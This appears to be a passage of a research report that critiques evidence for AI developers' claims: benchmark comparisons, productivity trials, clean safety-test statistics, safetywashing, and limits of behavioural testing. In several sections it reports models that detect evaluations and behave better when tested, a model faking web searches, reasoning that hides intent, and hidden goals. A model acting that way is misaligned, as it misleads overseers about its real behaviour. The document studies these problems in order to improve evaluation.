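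In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) tested ten of these against AdamW. Several of the earlier papers had used the same training recipe for AdamW. Changing only its learning rate (how far each adjustment moves the parameters) made AdamW up to twice as fast on a model with 100 million parameters. A comparison of a well-tuned new optimizer with the old recipe could therefore have shown a doubling in speed even if the new optimizer was no better than a well-tuned AdamW.

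Giving every optimizer the same settings doesn't solve this, because the best settings differ between optimizers. The best weight decay, for example, is about 0.1 for AdamW and about 0.6 for Lion, a similar optimizer. Wen and colleagues instead tuned each optimizer separately. They varied one setting at a time, kept any change that clearly improved the result, and repeated this for all the settings until no change helped. They did this for six combinations of model size and amount of data, then tuned only the most sensitive settings for six more. A full search on their largest models would have taken too much compute, so they predicted good settings from the pattern in the smaller ones.

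To measure speed, they fitted a curve to AdamW's results for each model size:

*L*(*D*) = *αD*^(−*B*) + *β*

Here *L* is the model's error in predicting text, *D* is the amount of training data, and *α*, *B* and *β* are constants. If a new optimizer reaches a given error with 10 billion tokens and AdamW would need 13 billion according to the curve, the speed-up is 1.3.

| Model size | Speed-up over well-tuned AdamW |
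|---|---|
| 130 million parameters | At most about 1.4 |
| 300 to 520 million | About 1.3 for the best optimizers |
| 1.2 billion | About 1.1 for the best optimizers |
| 7 billion (forecast only) | Muon, one of the best at smaller sizes, slightly worse than AdamW |

At 1.2 billion parameters, the faster optimizers no longer gave better average scores on other benchmarks. They can also use up to 10% more computation per step. The table doesn't include this extra computation, which could cancel out a 1.1-fold saving in data.

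The ranking also changed with the amount of data. Muon was usually the best when the amount was modest for the size of the model, but Soap and Kron overtook it when there was more. Some optimizers improve quickly at first and then level off, so the ranking could change during a single training run, and a developer who stopped the comparison halfway could honestly report the wrong winner.

Several of the new optimizers were consistently faster than AdamW, and the developers of Kimi K2, a much larger model than any in the study, chose a variant of Muon. Soap's inventors had tuned AdamW independently, and their claimed speedup of 1.4 times was the closest to what Wen and colleagues measured. So at least one team tested its own method fairly and got roughly the right answer.

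It is also uncertain whether the decline continues at the sizes that matter most, since the study stopped at 1.2 billion parameters and the 7-billion figure is an extrapolation. Semenov and colleagues ran a similar comparison and ranked the optimizers differently, which Wen and colleagues attribute mostly to the amount of data each experiment processed per step. Since two careful studies disagree about which optimizer is fastest at small scale, a developer would probably struggle to show that a whole route to superintelligence is the fastest.

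### Whether developers report their scores accurately

A comparison can be unfair even if all its numbers are correct, as developers' numbers often are. The research organisation Epoch AI compared published scores on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, with the results of its own tests. The comparison covered eight leading models, each from a different developer and released between 2023 and 2025.

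| Model | Published score | Epoch AI's score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.7 | 84.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.9 | 73.2 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5 | 71.7 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8 | 67.0 |
| Grok 4 | 87.5 | 87.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4 | 84.8 |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1 | 70.7 |
| Mistral Large | 48.6 | 51.3 |

Six published scores were a little higher than Epoch AI's and two were lower. None of the differences was statistically significant, and Epoch AI concluded that systematic overstatement is rare. (Mistral hadn't published a score, so its figure came from an outside evaluator whose results it endorsed.)

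The test could have missed modest exaggeration. Epoch AI's scores have a standard error of 2 to 3.2 points, so a developer would have had to overstate its result by about four to six points for the difference to stand out. The seven developers that published their own figures reported scores that were higher than Epoch AI's by an average of 1.1 points, with a standard error of about 1. That average is consistent with complete honesty, but also with developers routinely publishing the better of two runs.

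For this kind of benchmark, a developer's published score seems a reasonable guide to what an outsider would measure. But GPQA Diamond is unusually simple to run, because the model reads a question and chooses an answer. When a model has to act over many steps, the tester has many more decisions to make.

### One model with two scores

One of those decisions concerns the harness, the software around a model during a test, such as its tools, memory and retries. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, launched in September 2026, shows how much difference the harness can make.

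ARC-AGI-3 is a set of games without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal by trying things. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for two harnesses. The Standard harness is the same for every developer's model and carries forward only the notes that the model saves. The Provider Adapter uses features that OpenAI designed for its own models. These features preserve the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compress long histories so that the model can reuse its earlier work.

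| Reasoning effort | Standard harness (approximate cost) | Provider Adapter (approximate cost) |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% ($26,000) | 98.6% ($17,000) |
| High | 54.8% ($41,000) | 99.9% ($19,000) |
| Low | 17.5% ($38,000) | 98.0% ($21,000) |
| None | 35.2% ($50,000) | 96.7% ($23,000) |

Astra did far better with the Provider Adapter and no extra reasoning than with the Standard harness and maximum reasoning, at a slightly lower cost. On this benchmark, good memory helped more than additional reasoning.

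Both scores are genuine. ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare models under equal conditions, and the Provider Adapter to measure how well a model does with its developer's own tools. It is a mistake to compare a score from one with a score from the other. According to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, many people compared Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% that GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, scored on the Standard harness. TNW admits that it did the same. The fair comparison is between the two models' scores on the Standard harness, 62.7% and 7.8%, which is still an eightfold increase.

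A developer could object that the higher score is the relevant one because customers will use the model with its best harness. That's reasonable if competitors' models get their best harnesses too. TNW reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, which had scored 30.2%, completed every level with a harness built by Nvidia. Astra scored about twice as high as Opus 5 under the Standard harness, but if both models can finish the games with suitable software, comparing them with their best harnesses might show no difference in completion.

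Claims that compare a model with people need the same care. OpenAI's launch page quotes Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize as saying that Astra beat the human baseline for efficiency on 96% of levels. ARC Prize did find that Astra used fewer actions on those levels than the median person who had completed the level, in a group of testers drawn from about 500 members of the public. But Astra did so with the Provider Adapter, a detail missing from the quotation.

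A Fortune analysis, described by TNW, found that five metrics on the launch page also changed after publication. Astra's hallucination rate, for example, went from 4.2% to 2% and back to 4.2%. Some of the edits helped Anthropic's models, and one industry researcher told Fortune that scores routinely shift in the last hours before a launch. Developers could avoid much of the suspicion about such edits by stating what they changed and why.

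### Feeling faster and being faster

Benchmarks measure AI systems working alone, but many claims about speed concern people who work with AI, including the people who build it. These people can badly misjudge how AI affects their speed.

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomised trial by METR. Sixteen programmers listed 246 real tasks from software projects that they had worked on for five years on average. METR randomly decided, for each task, whether they could use AI. When AI was allowed, they mostly used Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet through Cursor, a code editor.

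Before starting, the programmers predicted that AI would cut the time per task by 24%. Afterwards they thought it had cut the time by 20%. Tasks actually took 19% longer when the programmers were allowed to use AI. Outside experts in economics had predicted a 39% reduction, and those in machine learning 38%.

The design avoided problems with earlier studies, which had counted lines of code or the number of changes submitted. Both can rise without anyone getting more done. The programmers instead defined each task before they knew whether they could use AI. However, the 95% confidence interval ran from 2% to 39% longer, and the setting was unfavourable to AI because the programmers knew their large, demanding projects extremely well. Becker and colleagues stated that they were not concluding that AI is unhelpful elsewhere or that later models would slow programmers down. METR (2025) worried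 that readers would overgeneralise the result, partly because it had recently found that AI systems could complete tasks that take people one to two hours.

#### The follow-up

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 57 programmers, ten of whom had taken part in the first, and more than 800 tasks. The following February, METR (2026) reported that tasks took 18% less time with AI for the returning programmers (confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more) and 4% less for the new ones (15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include zero change.

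METR considers these figures unreliable and probably too low, because many people no longer wanted to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of the programmers withheld some tasks that they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided anything that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made the problem worse.

Leaving out a few tasks can greatly change an experiment's result. Suppose nine tasks take 2 hours each by hand and 1.8 hours with AI, while a tenth takes 20 hours by hand and 2 with AI. AI cuts the total from 38 hours to 18.2, a saving of 52%. If the programmer leaves out the tenth task, the measured saving is 10%. It also becomes harder to recruit a control group as AI becomes more helpful, because fewer people are willing to work without it.

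Surveys avoid that problem, but they rely on the kind of impression that misled the first group. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but estimated that it made their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on how METR asked. The two can differ because people use AI for tasks they wouldn't otherwise have done. For example, a researcher who builds a data dashboard in an hour instead of a week has saved a week only if the dashboard was worth building.

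METR's own staff reported the smallest gains of any group, perhaps because they knew about the earlier trial. Seven respondents said on two or more questions that AI had made their work at least ten times as valuable. METR could look at the public output of two of them, and was confident that both were exaggerating.

### Anthropic's figures on its own research

The same difficulty arises when an AI company measures how much AI has sped up its own research. METR notes that Anthropic's system cards for Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 used surveys of fewer than 20 people, and that the card for Claude Mythos used a poll of 130 people in the company's chat system. METR recommends larger surveys that ask about value instead of speed, preferably answered by managers or productivity researchers.

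Anthropic has also published measures that don't depend on how fast people feel they are working. In a September 2026 post on the pace of AI development, it estimated that Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. An increase that large is unlikely to be only noise. But Anthropic used its own models to rate the work, so an error in how Claude judges its own contribution would affect the whole index. Outsiders could check for such an error by rating a random sample of the same work without seeing Claude's ratings.

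Even a perfectly accurate index would not measure speed. Anthropic has found that as Claude writes more code, human review becomes the bottleneck, according to TNW's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. The company calls this an example of Amdahl's law. If AI speeds up a share *p* of the work by a factor *s*, and the rest takes as long as before, the whole becomes faster by

1 ÷ (1 − *p* + *p*/*s*)

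If *p* is 26% and AI does that part instantly, the whole process is only 1.35 times as fast. To double the speed of research, AI would have to take over at least half of the work, even if it did its share instantly. This calculation is simplified, because Claude's 26% may include useful experiments that nobody would otherwise have run, or experiments that weren't worth running. A better measure would be how long the company takes to reach results of a fixed difficulty, though few results are similar enough to compare easily.

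### From a speed-up to a date

Even a well-measured speed-up may give a developer only a short lead. Genewein and colleagues, cited earlier, estimated that effective compute grows about tenfold a year. At that rate, a method that halves the computing power needed for a given result equals about 3.6 months of ordinary progress. The 1.4-fold speed-up that the best optimizers achieved on the smallest models equals about seven and a half weeks, and the 1.1-fold speed-up on the largest about 15 days. Competitors can also erase the lead by adopting the method once it is published.

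The method that leads now may not keep leading. The ranking of the optimizers changed when Wen and colleagues increased the data eightfold, and reaching superintelligence might take a much bigger change. ARC Prize also cautions that its games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of the real world, and it does not claim that Astra is AGI despite the 99.9% result.

These experiments all compare methods on tasks that people can already set and grade. None measures whether a method would reach superintelligence or how long that would take, and nobody yet knows how to run an experiment that measures either.

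## Tests offered as proof of safety

Developers mostly support safety claims with tests in which nothing went wrong, or in which things went wrong less often than before. The number of trials limits what such a test can show, however well the developer ran it.

### What a clean test can rule out

The 3/*n* rule from the first section follows from a short calculation. If a model fails at a rate *p*, the chance that *n* independent trials all go well is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The upper limit is the value of *p* at which that chance drops to 5%:

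*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

The 3 is the natural logarithm of 20, rounded up slightly. The approximation is poor for small tests. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI that acts in the physical world, gives exact limits of 13.9% after 20 trials without a failure and 5.8% after 50.

| Clean trials | Upper limit on the failure rate | Failures this allows in a billion uses |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5.8% | 58 million |
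| 1,000 | 0.3% | 3 million |
| 100,000 | 0.003% | 30,000 |
| 3 million | One in a million | 1,000 |

To support a claim that its system fails less than once in a million trials, a developer needs about 3 million trials with no failures, or about 4.7 million if one trial fails.

Doctors have used this rule for decades. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, a reminder aimed at surgeons, credits it to the statistician Hanley, who explained it in a 1983 paper called *If nothing goes wrong is everything alright?* *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises anyone who reads that a drug caused no serious harm to also ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for harm, how many patients they followed, and for how long.

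Both questions apply to AI. If the software that grades a model's answers misses half of the failures, 1,000 apparently clean trials are consistent with a failure rate as high as 0.6%, instead of 0.3%. If each trial is a single answer, the test can't detect an agent that starts to misbehave after 300 steps.

Even trials that resemble real use can miss a rare situation. Suppose a model behaves dangerously only in a situation that arises in one in 10,000 real conversations. A random sample of 1,000 conversations has about a 90% chance of missing it.

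### How much a clean result should change a reader's mind

The 3/*n* rule gives a limit on the failure rate, but not how strongly a clean result favours a safer model over a more dangerous one. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates this with Bayes' rule, comparing the hypothesis that the model fails at some worrying rate with the hypothesis that it fails half as often. The table applies Kaur's formula to 520 clean trials, the size of the public benchmark AdvBench, for a reader who initially considers the two equally likely.

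| Worrying failure rate | Chance that the model has it, after 520 clean trials |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 7% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 44% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 49% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 49.9% |

So passing the same test is strong evidence against common failures but very weak evidence against rare ones. At a failure rate of one in 10,000, a single failure would nearly double the odds that the model is the more dangerous kind, while seeing no failures would lower them by less than 3%.

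A bigger benchmark helps only up to a point. If 100,000 prompts is the most a developer can run, a clean result can't halve the odds of a danger that occurs less often than about 1.4 times in 100,000. Kaur concludes that current benchmarks are adequate for common harms but several orders of magnitude too small for rare, catastrophic ones.

Skilled testers can do better than a fixed list of prompts. Suppose a tester can make a dangerous model misbehave 90% of the time and a safe one only 10% of the time. One failed attempt then divides the odds of danger by nine. A benchmark would need about 4,400 prompts to do the same at a failure rate of one in 1,000. But if the tester succeeds 90% of the time against every model, a failed attempt is no evidence at all. Readers therefore need to know how often the same testers succeed against safe and dangerous models, as well as how often they succeeded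 against the developer's model.

### Rare failures in models that keep changing

Testers can estimate how close a model comes to a rare failure without waiting for one. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimated the probability that each query would produce a given bad behaviour, rather than recording only whether it did so once. The highest of these probabilities grew predictably with the number of queries, which let them forecast behaviour for up to 1,000 times as many queries as they had tested. At best, this method replaces 3 million trials with a few thousand queries, but each query takes extra work, and testers must first think of the behaviour to look for.

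Failures nobody has thought of are harder to test for. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) develops a way to limit the probability that a released system will fail in a way its testers never saw. The method ignores how severe a failure would be, a limitation stated in the paper. A limit of one in a million could be excellent if the unseen failure is a wrong recipe, but it allows one expected death per use if the failure could kill a million people.

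The count of clean answers also starts again at zero with each new model, because the old model's 3 million don't show how the new one will answer. The developer can reuse the questions but has to generate and grade new answers, often within a few weeks. Even after a model is released, developers change its instructions and tools, and people find new uses for it.

In OpenAI's *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took real ChatGPT conversations with an earlier model, removed the last answer, and had the new model write its own. They graded the new answers for 20 kinds of misbehaviour and used the results to predict how often each would occur after release. For GPT-5.4, they settled their main predictions before looking at how the model behaved after release.

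When the rate of a misbehaviour changed by at least half, the simulation correctly predicted the direction 84% of the time. On the kinds of misbehaviour that OpenAI's existing tests with difficult prompts also covered, it was right 92% of the time, compared with 54% for those tests. For GPT-5.4, however, it did no better on average than assuming that the new model would misbehave as often as the last one.

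The simulation's worst error was on "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues blame most of this error on differences between the simulated and real software, which they think engineers can fix.

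They also found that misbehaviour rates often varied more over the time a single model was in use than between that model and the next one. Updates to the model's instructions may explain part of this variation, but it suggests that one month's rate is only a rough guide to the next month's.

Other developers should publish this kind of evidence, because it includes a forecast that outsiders can compare with an outcome. But it would probably miss rare catastrophes. If one conversation in 10 million ends in disaster, a simulation of a million conversations has only about a 10% chance of including one. The main study also left out business customers, coding agents and conversations with attached files, and it tested one answer at a time.

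### Safety scores that rise with capability

A developer can also raise a safety score without doing any safety work. "Safetywashing" is the practice of presenting progress in capability or publicity as progress in safety, and Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, measured how easily benchmarks allow it. Their method had three steps:

1. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks, covering subjects such as mathematics and general knowledge.
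2. They combined these into one capability score per model, using the weighted combination along which the models differed most (the first principal component). It accounted for about 71% of the variation.
3. They compared the models' order on that score with their order on each safety benchmark. A correlation of 100% means the same order, −100% the reverse order, and 0 no relation.

For comparison, the capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5% with each other. Ren and colleagues called anything below 40% low.

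| Benchmark | What it is meant to measure | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Supervision of AI by people who know less than it does | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Knowledge of everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers people prefer | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Equal treatment of different groups | 33.2% |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Refusing harmful requests under attack | −31.4% |
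| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding unethical behaviour in text games | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | Not just repeating the user's opinion | −66.8% |
| WMDP (biology) | Lacking knowledge useful for weapons | −87.5% |

Scores on the first four mostly tracked capability. So did scores on GPQA, the science test Epoch AI used to check developers' published capability scores. Researchers had also used GPQA for work on supervising AI. Scores on bias and on resisting jailbreaks were largely unrelated to capability. More capable models did worse on the last three. This is nearly automatic for WMDP, because a model loses points for answering correctly.

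The choice of metric can decide a test's result. Suppose model A is always 80% confident and right 90% of the time, while model B is always 60% confident and right 60% of the time. B's confidence matches its accuracy exactly, and A's is off by ten points. But the Brier score, a common measure that averages the squared difference between confidence and outcome, is 0.10 for A and 0.24 for B. Lower is better, so A comes out ahead because it is right more often. Across language models, Ren and colleagues found a 95.5% correlation between Brier scores and accuracy, and a 20.1% correlation between accuracy and a measure of calibration error alone.

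They concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks largely reflect capability. Those benchmarks are still useful, since users benefit if larger models really do repeat fewer misconceptions. But the developer's safety work may not have caused the improvement, and a company that cites such a score to show it is safer than its rivals may only be showing that it has a bigger model. With only 26 models, the weaker correlations are imprecise, so the order of the middle rows in the table could easily change.

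#### What later studies found

Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, extended the question to agents, using up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025. In R-Judge, one of the benchmarks they used, a model judges whether records of an agent's actions are safe or unsafe. The main score correlated strongly with general knowledge, but the fraction of safe records that a model correctly called safe, calculated from the same answers, hardly correlated with it.

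R-Judge's main score has another weakness. A program that always answers "unsafe" scores 0.69, more than five of the 21 models that gave valid answers, even though all five could tell safe from unsafe to some extent.

Wang and colleagues also report a correlation that disappeared when they tested more models. Among their first seven models, those that were better at recognising safe records were worse at refusing harmful tasks, with a correlation of −0.64. With 18 models, the correlation was +0.02. A developer that compares its new model with six others could find an equally strong correlation by chance.

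*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) compared 56 benchmarks and found that benchmarks with the same capability label tended to rank models similarly, but those with the same safety label did not. It cautions that this doesn't show that the tests are bad, since one safety label can cover several things. Still, a good score on one "honesty" test is weak evidence that a model would score well on another.

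### From test results to a decision to release

Developers also test whether a model could help someone cause a catastrophe, for example with a biological weapon or a cyberattack. Until mid-2025, the leading companies argued that their models were safe to release because they lacked such capabilities. The scores in their system cards often didn't seem to support this.

OpenAI reported four tests of biological knowledge and troubleshooting for its o3 model. OpenAI said o3's score on the first was nearing the maximum, and its models matched or beat human experts on the other three. OpenAI wrote that its models were "on the cusp" of giving novices meaningful help, but didn't explain why it concluded from these results that they couldn't do so already. Google DeepMind gave results from six multiple-choice tests for Gemini 2.5 Pro, without human scores for comparison. Anthropic said Claude Opus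 4 might be dangerous in this way and Claude Sonnet 4 was not, but mostly didn't explain its thresholds or which tests led to these conclusions.

The companies may have been right. A model that scores at expert level on a written test may still be unable to guide a beginner through months of practical work, and short tests don't require the long memory that real projects do. These are reasonable grounds for setting a high threshold, but the developer has to present them and state in advance what score would change its conclusion. Otherwise, it can explain away any result by saying the test was too easy.

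The scores may also have been too low, because finding out what a model can do takes effort. On part of a benchmark for AI research tasks, Claude 3.6 Sonnet scored 0.21 in Anthropic's test and 0.51 in an earlier test by METR, though Anthropic said the two scores weren't directly comparable. Google DeepMind first reported about 0.15 on its own test of AI research and later about 0.72, after it allowed the model several attempts.

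A developer wants high scores to report in a launch announcement, but a low score on a test for dangerous capabilities lets it release the model sooner and with fewer safeguards. A reader could reasonably ask whether the model had the same tools, memory and number of attempts in both kinds of test.

#### When safety depends on safeguards

Later in 2025, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI began to say that their most powerful models might have dangerous biological capabilities. Their case for safety then rested on two other claims: that filters would stop people from misusing the models through the companies' services, and that nobody could steal the models and run them without the filters.

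The evidence for these claims varied. Anthropic and OpenAI each outlined how its filters worked and published reasonable evidence that they were fairly robust. Google DeepMind revealed almost nothing about its own filters. xAI said it had filters but didn't explain what they were or how well they performed.

The companies gave less evidence about theft. Anthropic said it was well protected against most attackers, including organised criminals. But shortly before it had to meet its standard, it added an exception for employees who had, or could request, access to the systems that process the model. OpenAI said it had sufficiently reduced the risk but didn't specify which attackers it had in mind.

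Outside testers have often defeated safeguards that developers had published as effective. Even if a filter stops 99% of attempts, someone who makes 100 independent attempts has a 63% chance of getting through at least once. A developer therefore also needs to detect repeated attempts and block the people who make them.

*Mind the Mitigation Gap* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) recommends that developers test every model both without its safeguards and with them. The first test shows how dangerous the model could be if the safeguards fail, and the second shows how well they work. At that time, OpenAI had reported both tests for o1, Anthropic had reported only the test without safeguards for Claude 3.5, and Google had reported only the test with safeguards for Gemini 1.5.

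They illustrated the point with older models. GPT-4o and o1 both scored 70% to 75% on a test of potentially dangerous chemistry knowledge, but in a second test GPT-4o complied with half of the dangerous requests, while o1 complied with fewer than 15%. Gemini 1.5 Pro also complied with fewer than 15%, but it scored only 45% on the knowledge test. If the safeguards on both o1 and Gemini failed, o1 would be the bigger worry, and a report on refusals alone would not show that.

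### Claims to have the best-aligned model

Some developers compare their models' alignment with that of other developers' models. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, it said it suspected the model was the best-aligned from any developer. The hedge was fair, because such rankings depend heavily on the test used.

Which model comes first depends heavily on the benchmark and how it is scored. Wang and colleagues ran three agent benchmarks on the same 18 models. They calculated two scores for R-Judge and one for each of the others, and a different model came first on each of the four scores.

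| What the score rewards | Highest-scoring model |
|---|---|
| Not completing harmful tasks (AgentHarm) | Llama 3.1 8B |
| Resisting instructions hidden in the data it reads (InjecAgent) | GPT-4.1 nano |
| Correctly calling safe records safe (R-Judge) | o3-mini |
| Judging safe and unsafe records equally well (R-Judge) | DeepSeek V3 |

Depending on the test they cited, Meta, OpenAI and DeepSeek could each have advertised the safest of the 18 models, and OpenAI could have done so for two models. Llama 3.1 8B, which scored best on harmful tasks, came last at recognising safe records, identifying only 4% of them. It is also a small model, and AgentHarm scores how much of a harmful task a model completes, so a model that attempts a harmful task and fails can look as safe as one that refuses.

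A developer that designs its own comparison has a further advantage. It has probably trained its model to avoid the behaviour that its tests look for, while its rivals were working from other lists. This is the same problem as comparing a well-tuned new training method with a badly tuned old one. A fairer comparison would use tests that none of the developers had seen. (The next section covers tests that laboratories have run on each other's models.)

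A developer's best-aligned model so far can also be its riskiest. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) points out that GPT-5 could count as less safe than GPT-2, because GPT-2 couldn't help design a weapon. If a new model misbehaves half as often per task as the old one, but people trust it with ten times as many tasks, it will misbehave five times as often in total. If it is also more capable, each case may do more damage.

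### Models that can tell they are being tested

All of these tests assume that a model behaves the same way when it isn't being tested. Evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell that it is being tested, makes this doubtful. Williams and colleagues measured it for GPT-5.2 in three ways. They asked a separate copy of the model whether a transcript came from a test or from real use. They also used software to search the model's written reasoning for statements that it was being tested, and for "metagaming", which is reasoning about how someone would check or grade its work.

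| Measure | Real conversations | Conventional tests |
|---|---|---|
| Separate copy judged the transcript to be a test | 5.38% | 98.9% to 100% |
| Reasoning included metagaming | 0.12% | 0.84% to 76.0% |
| Reasoning stated that it was in an alignment test | 0.018% | 1.2% to 26.8% (alignment tests only) |

The first row shows that GPT-5.2 can recognise nearly every conventional test when asked to, often from obvious clues such as exam-style questions. It doesn't show that the model was thinking about being tested during the test. The other two rows come closer to measuring that, and their rates were hundreds of times higher in alignment tests than in real use. The software also judged more often in alignment tests than in real use that such thoughts had affected the model's decisions.

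A small change in behaviour can badly distort a test's result. Suppose a model misbehaves 2% of the time when it thinks the situation is real and 0.1% of the time when it suspects a test. If it suspects a test in 90% of tests and in 5% of real conversations, the tests will show a misbehaviour rate of 0.29%, while the real rate is about 1.9%. Running more tests would make the 0.29% estimate more precise but no closer to the real rate.

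The 3/*n* rule also fails here, because it requires independent trials. Kaur points out that a model that adopts one strategy whenever it detects a test has, in effect, made a single decision. A million clean answers could then show little more than that the model detected the test.

OpenAI's simulated conversations are a partial answer. On all three measures, the rates in these conversations were within a factor of 2.6 of the rates in real use, presumably because people had written the questions for their own purposes. The method is harder to apply to agents, which need files, websites and other tools that respond realistically. In a test on OpenAI's internal coding work, another model simulated those tools. When it had enough information about the original session, a GPT-5.4 judge could barely distinguish the simulated sessions from real ones. This is encouraging, though a more capable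 model might notice differences that the judge missed.

### What written reasoning reveals

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it for signs of bad intentions. This can expose a plan that the final answer conceals, but only if the relevant reasoning appears in the text.

*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) examined 3,000 outputs from each of six openly available models on MASK, a test of honesty. At least 93.9% of each model's outputs contained no sign that the model knew it was being tested. The models may not have known, but GPT-5.2 could recognise almost any conventional test when asked and mentioned being tested far less often. The absence of such signs is therefore poor evidence that a model doesn't know it is being tested.

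Williams and colleagues acknowledge that they also depend on written reasoning. They say that detecting deceptive or strategic behaviour often requires the model's reasoning to reveal its intent, which it generally still seems to do. They warn that future models may write less readable reasoning, leave out important steps, or learn to hide what they intend. A developer could teach a model to hide its intent by accident. If the model is penalised whenever its reasoning mentions cheating, it can avoid the penalty by not cheating or by not mentioning it.

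Losing access to a model's reasoning might do only modest harm to tests based on ordinary conversations. When graders couldn't see the reasoning, the average error of OpenAI's forecasts for misaligned behaviour rose from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1, a difference that could have been due to chance. The loss would matter most for detecting deception, because a deceptive model's final answer is designed to look innocent.

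A system card that cites a model's reasoning as evidence of good intentions, because the reasoning shows no sign of bad ones, should also report how well that reasoning reflects what the model does. One way to check is to give the model a secret reason to prefer one answer and count how often it mentions that reason. If the count falls from one model to the next, clean reasoning from the newer model is weaker evidence.

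### What no test of behaviour can show

Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* that behavioural tests cannot verify some safety claims. A model with no hidden goal and a model that hides its goal whenever it might be in a test produce the same test results, so more tests of this kind cannot distinguish them.

They accept testing as sufficient for showing that a model has a capability, or for setting limits on bias or on specified kinds of error, and they regard safety cases built on it as legitimate for moderate risks. They object to using it as proof that a model has no hidden objective and doesn't deceive. They call a safety claim, even a true one, "fragile" if outsiders can't reproduce the check or if the evidence is the wrong kind to support the conclusion.

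They propose looking inside the model as well. A probe is a simple program that learns to recognise a pattern in a model's internal activity. In one experiment they cite, probes caught 95% to 99% of deceptive answers while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones. Even probes this accurate would flag mostly honest answers if deception were rare. If 100 of a million answers were deceptive, the probes would catch 95 to 99 of them and wrongly flag about 10,000 honest ones. Researchers also have to train probes on known examples of deception, and a superintelligence's deception might produce different internal activity.

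One argument for current practice is that aviation and medicine also rely on tests and probabilities, and manage well. Seth and Sankarapu answer that engineers understand how aircraft fail and physics limits what an aircraft can do, whereas nobody can yet establish such limits for advanced AI. Unlike an aircraft, an AI system may also behave better because it is being tested.

Another reply is that developers can make a model safe without knowing its goals, by restricting what it can do and monitoring it closely. Seth and Sankarapu agree that this helps, but say it addresses a different question. These controls may safely contain a dangerous model, but they don't show that the model is harmless. They might be enough for a model that people could contain, but a developer that claims superintelligence will be safe because it is aligned needs evidence about the model's goals.

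The objection they take most seriously is that internal evidence could be just as fragile. A probe might work reliably and still detect something other than deception, and a developer could train a model to satisfy the probe. They propose combining three kinds of internal evidence (probes, experiments that alter parts of the model, and comparisons before and after safety training) and having an independent group reproduce each one. They admit that parts of this aren't yet practical for the largest models. If this approach can't be made to work, they think governments should stop asking developers for proof that nobody can provide.

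They also say they would change their minds if, for example, there were evidence that testers who look only at behaviour routinely find hidden goals before release. Researchers could test this by training hidden goals into some models and not others, then asking rival teams to tell them apart. In one such blind contest, teams with tools for looking inside the model did much better than a team without access to the model's data. If teams that could only talk to the models started to win these contests, a developer's clean test results would deserve considerably more trust.

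## Review by outsiders with inside access

A developer that tests its own system chooses the tests, scores the results and decides what to publish. Outsiders with access to the company's models, records and staff can take over some of those decisions, or at least check them. Nvidia had this kind of access when it looked privately at Safe Superintelligence Inc., but an investor has no duty to tell the public what it saw. Evaluation organisations such as METR publish their findings, but the company under review often controls how much of the evidence becomes public.

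### When the seller pays for the test

Since the mid-1990s, researchers have compared industry-funded drug trials with other trials. *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science* describes a 2017 review by Cochrane, an organisation that summarises medical evidence. The review combined 75 of these comparisons, covering more than 8,000 trials. Its results were much the same as those of earlier reviews, including Cochrane's previous edition, which drew on 48 papers. According to *How Basic Scientists Help the Pharmaceutical Industry Market Drugs*, that edition found that industry-sponsored studies were more likely to report that a treatment worked, less likely to find harms, and more likely to recommend the treatment.

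*Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* reports that results favoured the sponsor's product in 279 of 303 trials (92%) funded only by industry, and in 85 of 106 trials (80%) funded by industry and others together. Some of this difference may not be due to bias, because companies mostly pay for large trials of drugs that already look promising.

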